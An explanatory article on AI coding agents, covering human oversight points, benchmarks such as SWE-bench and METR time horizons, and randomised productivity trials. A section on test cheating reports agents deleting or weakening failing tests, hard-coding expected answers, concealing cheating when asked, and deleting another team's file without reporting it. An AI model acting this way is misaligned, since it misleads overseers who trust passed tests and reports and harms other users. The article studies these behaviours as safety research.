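# AI coding assistants under human oversight: what they can do, how much they speed up software work, and what this means for AI safety

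## What AI coding assistants do and where people check their work

An AI coding assistant is a tool that helps a person write or change software. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and source code that produces text or code on request. Programmers have used these tools in everyday work since about 2021, at first to suggest the next few lines of code. Many of the tools now carry out whole tasks, including testing, while people set the goal and check the result. This way of working has spread furthest in programming. In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that AI agents took through the public programming interface of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

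### From code completion to coding agents

Code completion came first and spread after June 2021, when GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where a large part of the world's software projects store their code, released a preview of Copilot. GitHub (2021) described the product as "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer types. The programmer accepts, changes or ignores each suggestion, so in principle someone looks at every line before it enters a file.

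Chat assistants followed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A programmer could now describe a problem in ordinary language, paste in code or an error message, and get back an explanation or new code. The programmer still had to copy that code into the right place, run it and report what went wrong. Quispe and Xu (2026) note in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that none of the assistants on sale by mid-2023 could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted.

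A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands itself, reacting to the results over many steps. The first well-known examples, Devin and SWE-agent, appeared in March 2024. Quispe and Xu say agents became a mass-market product between November 2024 and May 2025. In that period, Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot gained agent modes, Anthropic launched Claude Code, and OpenAI launched Codex. (OpenAI had already used the name Codex for the much simpler model behind the first Copilot.) The two older forms of assistant are still in use, and GitHub sells all three under the Copilot name.

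Estimates of how many programmers use agents vary. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming tools, 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals from late April, 59% used agents at work at all. Differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent probably explain more of the gap than growth does, since the surveys were only a few weeks apart and growth in that time cannot account for it.

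Counting actual code avoids relying on self-reports. The usual unit is the pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer or an agent submits for review before it joins the shared codebase. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request may still fail review or change a great deal before anyone accepts it.

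### One task, from bug report to release

Suppose an online shop's discount codes stop working for customers in California at 5 p.m. on the codes' last day. A programmer gets a bug report from a colleague and hands it to a coding agent.

The agent starts by searching the project for the code that handles expiry dates. It finds that the shop compares the expiry date with the date on its server, which runs on universal time and reaches midnight seven hours before California does. It then runs the project's tests, small programs that each exercise one part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. All of them pass, so no existing test covers this fault. The agent writes a new test with a Californian customer at six in the evening, and the test fails, which reproduces the bug. The agent changes the comparison to use the customer's time zone and runs all the tests again. The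 new test passes, but an older test for gift cards now fails because gift cards use the same code and have no customer attached. The agent reads the error message, changes its edit so that gift cards keep the old rule, and reruns the tests until all pass. It then opens a pull request that briefly describes the fault and the repair.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such a run into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, three phases that blend together and repeat until the task is complete. The model only produces text, some of which consists of commands. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs those commands and adds the results to the model's next input, and the model then produces the next step. A long task can take dozens of these steps.

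A person can intervene at six points in the example:

| Point of oversight | What the person decides | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Which fault to repair and what must stay as it is | Whatever the description leaves out, such as gift cards |
| Approving a plan | Whether a change to the shared date code is the right repair | Side effects that appear only when the code runs |
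| Answering permission prompts | Whether the agent may edit this file or run this command | Problems that no single action reveals |
| Reading the changes | Whether the new lines do what the bug report asked | Faults in code that the reader does not know well |
| Code review | Whether the pull request may join the shared codebase | Assumptions that the reviewer shares with the agent |
| Deciding to deploy | Whether and when customers get the new version | Faults that only real customers and real data expose |

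Code review here means that a program, or a person other than the author, reads and approves a proposed change. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared codebase, and deploying it means putting the changed software into use. Many companies automate deployment, which makes the merge the last human decision.

Products place these points differently. Claude Code usually works next to the programmer, who can stop it with a keystroke or type a correction while it runs. In its plan mode, it explores the project and proposes an approach without editing the source files. In its manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before every file edit and every command, and the person must approve the action before it runs. Other modes show fewer prompts or leave most approvals to an automatic check. The protection depends on someone reading the prompts. The Decoder reported that experienced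 users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newcomers. In Stack Overflow's survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

A coding assistant can also lose an instruction, such as "do not touch gift cards", during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session reaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start may get lost in the process, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the program loads at the start of each session.

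GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in the background for up to 59 minutes per session, and most of the human control comes at the end. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how a programmer assigns it a bug report, much as they would to a colleague. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, so a person must do both. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number. Without that rule, one person could request a change and approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

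### Checks that run without a person

Most automatic checking consists of running tests, and the results let an agent correct its own work. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. An agent that writes both the fix and the test can misread the bug report and repeat the mistake in both, so the test passes even though the fix is wrong.

Other checks look for particular dangers. By default Copilot cloud agent runs a program that searches its new code for known kinds of security flaw, looks up newly added outside components in a database of malicious and vulnerable ones, and scans for passwords and access keys left in the code. A second AI system reviews the changes as well. In its GitHub's *Application card*|

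 the company warns that automated review can miss problems, above all in large or complex changes, and can report problems that do not exist, and it tells customers to add careful human review.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts an agent's access to files, networks and other systems. Copilot cloud agent works in a sandbox that lasts for only one session. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorised addresses, and the agent can send changes to only one branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main codebase untouched. Claude Code has wider access when it runs on a programmer's own computer, where, with permission, it can run any command that the programmer could.

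Version control records every change to a codebase, so people can return to an earlier state. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it. Both safeguards cover only files. Anthropic states that Claude Code's copies cannot reverse actions on databases, outside services or deployments. If the agent in the example rewrites the date code badly, the programmer can restore the earlier version in seconds, but if it deletes the table of customers' discount codes, the programmer will need a separate backup to recover it.

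### Speedup, output and value

Claims about what these tools achieve often mix up three quantities. Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a task that shrinks from six hours to four has a speedup of 1.5. Output is what a person or company produces in a given period, such as lines of code, pull requests or finished features. Value is what the resulting software is worth to the people who use or pay for it, after accounting for its faults and upkeep.

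A large speedup in coding can produce only a small speedup overall, because programmers also spend time in meetings, on design and on other people's code. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes a share p of working time and AI speeds it up by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If coding takes 40% of the week and AI doubles its speed, the whole job goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only about 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the same logic to whole organisations and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

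Output can also rise by more than the speedup when agents write longer code than a task needs, or when people use them for work they would otherwise have skipped, since doing that extra work saves no time. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The value of the work may rise by less than either output or speed. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises research by Google's DORA programme which found that AI raises the throughput of software teams but often reduces stability.

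### Two ways to estimate the effect

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use the assistant, or which tasks it may be used on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average, including in skill and enthusiasm, so a difference in results beyond ordinary random variation comes from the tool. Trials are therefore strong evidence of cause and effect, but they usually cover a limited set of people and tasks, and the tools may change before the results appear.

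When access to the tool was not randomly assigned, researchers can use a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change among people who adopted the tool with the change over the same period among people who had not yet adopted it. If adopters go from 10 to 16 pull requests a month while the others go from 8 to 11, the estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3 extra pull requests a month. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and trends that affect both. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

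Quispe and Xu used this design on 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months. They compared people who first used Claude Code between April and September 2025 with people who started later, using only the months before the later group began. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they excluded every change that listed Claude as a co-author, so the agent's own contributions do not account for all of it. However, some developers may have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, in which case the project explains part of the increase. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

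### Why faster coding matters for AI safety

People build AI models by writing code that prepares data, runs the training and measures the result, and they now use coding agents for much of this work. AI research automation means that AI systems do a growing share of building better AI systems. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Faster coding alone would not be enough, because someone must still choose the experiments, judge the results and supply the computing power. For safety, it matters how much the tools speed up the whole process and whether people can still check the work as it accelerates. If they cannot, Anthropic warns, the rare cases of misaligned behaviour in today's models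 could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

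## How coding ability is tested, and what current models can do

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way, to measure what coding agents can do. Each task in SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, includes a real codebase, a real bug report and a set of tests, as in the discount-code example.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem is based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that people had already resolved with a pull request. The model receives the issue's text and the codebase as it was before the pull request, and must write its own fix.

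Two sets of tests then decide the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The tests in one set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The tests in the other set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch fixes that break something else. The model can't see the tests and must pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45 of them.

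Some of the failures occurred because the issues were too vague to act on or the tests rejected good repairs. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one separately, and kept 500 that seemed sound. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. The best score was 74.9% about a year after the benchmark's publication and 80.9% in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reached 93.9%.

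### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark by the time of that last score. Progress had slowed over the winter, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

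In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these problems came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and its description covered only one of them although the tests checked all three.

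OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed at least roughly 50 of the 82. A strong model can sometimes use a project's conventions to guess what a badly written test requires, but it may also have seen the answer.

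OpenAI found plenty of evidence that models had seen answers during training. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. In a separate case, GPT-5.2 worked out from its memory of a project's release notes that the hidden tests would need a parameter the issue did not explicitly ask for.

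OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose quickly. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it in June 2026. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had been at about that level in February.

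### Measuring ability in human working time

A score of 80% means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore reports ability in terms of how long tasks take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time experts need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%.

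METR begins by timing people. It paid skilled testers extra for speed or success and, as a review on the blog emptysqua.re explains, took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average on which one very slow person has less effect. By March 2026 the suite held about 230 tasks from some 80 families, according to METR (2026). Each model then attempts each task around eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve can be written as

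P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives one half.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of four tasks. It succeeds all eight times on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, six times on a one-hour task, twice on a four-hour task and never on a 16-hour task. The best-fitting curve has an H of two hours and a k of about 2, and it predicts success rates of 98%, 80%, 20% and 2% for the four tasks. The model's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

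The horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the model may finish much sooner. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours means it can solve problems that would take a person that long.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| A leading model of the time | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
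| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported by The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's first study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. The November 2026 figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise in a year.

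### What the horizon leaves out

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on 12-hour tasks. Whether that is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the result. If a reliable test takes a minute, a person can rerun the agent until it succeeds. But if someone has to spend three hours reading the code, half of those reviews end in rejection. The 80% horizon is closer to what a busy team needs, and it can be much shorter, as it is for the invented model.

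METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the suite still had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. Locating the curve's midpoint requires failures as well as successes, so a figure such as "at least 16 hours" is safer than an exact one. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are partly estimates of how long people would take, because timing many experts for several weeks each would be slow and expensive.

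The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase in time horizons from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 50 minutes a year later falls within this range, so it probably looks more impressive than it was. The later increase from 50 minutes to a working week is outside this range, so the same caveat does not apply.

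The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for this. METR had counted only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look too short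 and recent growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

The kind of task matters most for AI research. A program can check most of METR's original tasks, and models are unusually good at such work because companies can train them on it directly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and a passed test can serve as the reward. There is no comparable signal for choosing a promising research direction, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. METR's November update therefore included work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither exercise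 is a coding task, but designing evaluations is a routine part of AI research.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Coding also involves judgement that tests do not capture. In the discount-code example, the agent could have copied the shop's whole date routine, changed the copy and left two nearly identical versions in the codebase. All the tests would have passed, but a maintainer, someone responsible for what goes into a project, would probably have rejected the change because developers would have to make every later repair twice.

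Cognition, the company behind the Devin coding agent, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a model's code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks have shown models can write correct code, and that the open question is whether they can write good code. In FrontierCode 1.1, an agent works alone on a single issue from a real open-source project. Its change is then checked against hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, breaks nothing else, builds cleanly and follows the project's style and conventions. A change can therefore pass every hidden test and still fail the benchmark. A team that merges code only because it passes tests would miss such failures.

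### Agents that cheat on their tests

An agent can also set out to pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write code that recognises the test's example and returns the expected answer, or weaken the test. In the online shop, it could delete the failing gift-card test and report that all tests pass.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both of Anthropic's newest models in the test, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models that anyone can download ranged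 from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent met the stated goal, but a check on free space would not show the damage.

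The order of the best models is uncertain because the differences between them are small compared with the plausible range for a single model, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, and this commercial tie is relevant when a few developers do so well.

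A low rate of cheating in one set of scenarios does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' submissions. Many companies give their coding agents much the same instruction when they ask for a change that passes the tests.

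Cheating damages oversight because people use a passed test as evidence about work they have not read closely. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 70 are right and pass the tests, and 3 of the 30 wrong ones pass by accident. About 4% of the 73 passing changes are then wrong. If the agent also cheats to get 12 of the other wrong changes through the tests, 85 changes pass and nearly 18% of those are wrong. Because more changes pass, the agent appears to have improved, and the people in charge have a reason to check its work less when they should be checking it more.

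The same thing can happen during training. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests and the model passes some of them by cheating, the training reinforces the cheating. According to Faisal's account of the Gray Swan results, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Hidden tests help because an agent cannot tailor its code to examples it has never seen. Forbidding the agent to edit the tests it has to pass also helps. Neither measure would have protected the other team's file in Gray Swan's storage scenario. Catching a cheat may also help less when several agents share a record of their work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Leaving rejected attempts where other agents can read them may therefore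 teach those agents how to cheat.

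## Randomised trials with individual developers

A benchmark measures what an agent can do alone. It does not measure how much time the agent saves a person, who also has to write instructions, wait, read the result and fix it. Randomised trials can measure this. The first ones tested code completion and found large gains in speed. A 2025 trial found that early agents slowed developers down, and a follow-up trial gave unreliable results because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

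### Code completion on one small task

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelance site Upwork. Each had to write the same small JavaScript program, which reads requests for web pages and returns the right page or an error code. A randomly chosen 45 received Copilot and a one-minute video about it, and the other 50 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. Each person's time ran from opening the assignment until their code passed all 12 tests, which participants could read. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

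Thirty-five people in each group finished. The group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, so Copilot users took 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3 times. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time. Programmers with less experience seemed to gain more.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The task probably matters more than their employment. It was small, tests defined exactly when it was finished, and similar programs are common in the public code that models are trained on. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they noted that the gain might differ on large shared projects.

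### Code completion at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer each offered Copilot to a randomly chosen group of their developers in 2022 or 2023. The companies ran these trials to decide whether to adopt the tool, and later shared the data with the researchers. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

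Across all three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error describes how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it is 26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 6% to 46%. The same calculation for each company gives much wider ranges:

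| Company | Developers analysed | Trial period | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | | +26.1% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for almost two-thirds of it. The manufacturer accounts for about 6%, even though it had twice as many developers as Microsoft.

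The ranges are wide, even with nearly 5,000 people in the trial, for two reasons. Developers completed no pull requests in most weeks, and many of those given access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers given access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but the company ended the trial early, in April, because developers in the other group had heard about AI assistants and wanted access too. Copilot use therefore differed much between the two groups for only a couple of months.

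To estimate the effect on actual users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If an offer of Copilot leads an extra 40% of a group to use it, and the group's average output rises by 8%, the estimated effect on those users is 20%. The division enlarges random noise along with the real effect. When the researchers compared the groups at Microsoft and Accenture by who had been offered Copilot, regardless of who used it, the gain was 4.7% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect.

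The headline figure excludes a second trial at Accenture. The company laid off 42% of the participants, and the researchers had no data on who had used Copilot. Using cautious assumptions about who had, they estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

Newer and more junior staff seemed to gain most. At Microsoft, developers with less than the median tenure, which is between two and four years, completed 39% more pull requests, while those with longer tenure completed 13% more. Junior developers completed 40% more and senior ones 7% more. Both gaps could be due to chance, but other measures of output show the same pattern.

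More pull requests need not mean more useful work, since a developer can split one change into three. Cui and colleagues answer that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. They also checked whether quality fell. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a slightly larger share of the changes. At Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%, which might mean that developers accepted suggestions first and looked for errors afterwards.

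### METR's trial in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, tried to avoid both artificial tasks and loose measures of productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts their study as the first independent randomised trial among the works it covers.

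METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had already set the task list, nobody could make AI look better by splitting up the work afterwards.

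On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's normal code review, and reported how long they worked, including time spent on any corrections the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

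Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and found S = 0.19, so the tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In terms of speedup, that is 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so a small loss fits the data almost as well as a large one. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI had turned out slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for that.

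### How fast the work felt

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they forecast 46 minutes with it, later estimated 48 and actually took 71. Outside experts who read a description of the trial made less accurate forecasts than the developers. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

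The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down, and they did not notice afterwards.

One participant, Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a project that imitates most of a web browser, later wrote about doing nine tasks with AI and ten without. Getting the agent to do all the work made dull jobs, such as writing dozens of similar tests, feel like a game. Denicola found this more fun than writing the tests by hand, but did not think it was faster. One job with AI, finding out why a test was slow, took over four hours instead of the forecast 30 minutes. A single overrun is weak evidence, since forecasts were wrong in both directions with and without AI, but Denicola's notes on the AI tasks describe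 many false starts. On the tasks without AI, Denicola "just sat down, started the screen recording, and coded with no distractions".

People sometimes underrate these tools. In the 2022 Copilot trial, participants guessed an average gain of 35%, well below the one measured. The group without Copilot, which had seen only a one-minute video about it, gave the same average guess, so the figure may reflect what people assume about such tools more than what they noticed while using one. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of the field, found that studies based on people's opinions mostly report benefits, while studies with objective measurements contain many more neutral and negative results. It also counted 187 different ways researchers had measured productivity or something close to it, which makes it hard to put a single number on the gap between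 opinion and measurement.

### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five.

Over-optimism comes first because the developers could have stopped using AI without losing anything if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. They kept using it because they believed it was helping.

The developers also knew their projects very well. AI slowed them more on kinds of work in which they rated themselves expert than on work where they would have had to look things up. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (small programs that run when someone saves a change to a project's history), guessed that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

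Project size was a third cause. In projects with a million lines of code, the agents edited unrelated parts of files, and developers lost time finding and removing those edits.

The fourth was that the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. Three-quarters read every line the AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings that METR analysed in detail, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this saved less time than using AI added.

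Much of what the developers knew was not written down. One developer mentioned a line of code that looked pointless but kept an unusual older case working, which a model had no way to detect. Denicola's agent also failed to follow conventions that it could have read in neighbouring files, such as linking to the bug report at the top of each test.

Most of this extra time went into oversight. These developers had high standards and read what the agent produced, and the 19% includes the time they spent reading. A team that merged unread code would have looked faster in such a trial but might have had to fix problems later. METR limited that risk by putting every change through the projects' usual review, and pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI.

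### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, pointed out that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, and that the one person with more than 50 hours of experience did get faster. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (arefiva, 2026) reports a gain of around 25% past 50 hours. It adds that METR considered the data too limited for a firm conclusion, and that a second developer later corrected the amount of experience they had reported.

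Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers, replied to Willison that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience than the developers in METR's trial. Over 90% of METR's developers had already worked with language models, and reviewers who saw the plan before the results had worried only about skill at writing prompts. The experts who forecast a large gain also knew how little experience the developers had. According to a comment in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. The technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear accused METR of ignorance about the learning curve. A statistical adviser to METR replied on the blog thezvi that if the curve were steep, the developers should have improved quickly during the trial, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to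 50 hours.

Given these replies, inexperience is unlikely to explain the whole result. But they do not show what people could do after several hundred hours, as Rush conceded. Rush also noted that developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, a complication that became important later. A trial would then show a larger gain from AI even if the tool had not improved.

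Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objected to the statistics. The simplest analysis of a trial assumes that allowing AI on one task does not affect what happens on another. That is plausible for patients who each take a pill, but here each developer did about 15 tasks in an order they chose, and something learned on one could help with the next. METR got similar results with several other methods, which suggests that the finding does not depend on how it was calculated but cannot rule out such spillovers.

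Sixteen people are also a small group to generalise from. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates what repeat trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials usually do. The estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more, with a 66–79% chance that AI slows people down on average. This much uncertainty seems right when generalising from the trial to all programmers, but the trial is much better evidence about how that spring's tools affected these developers on their projects.

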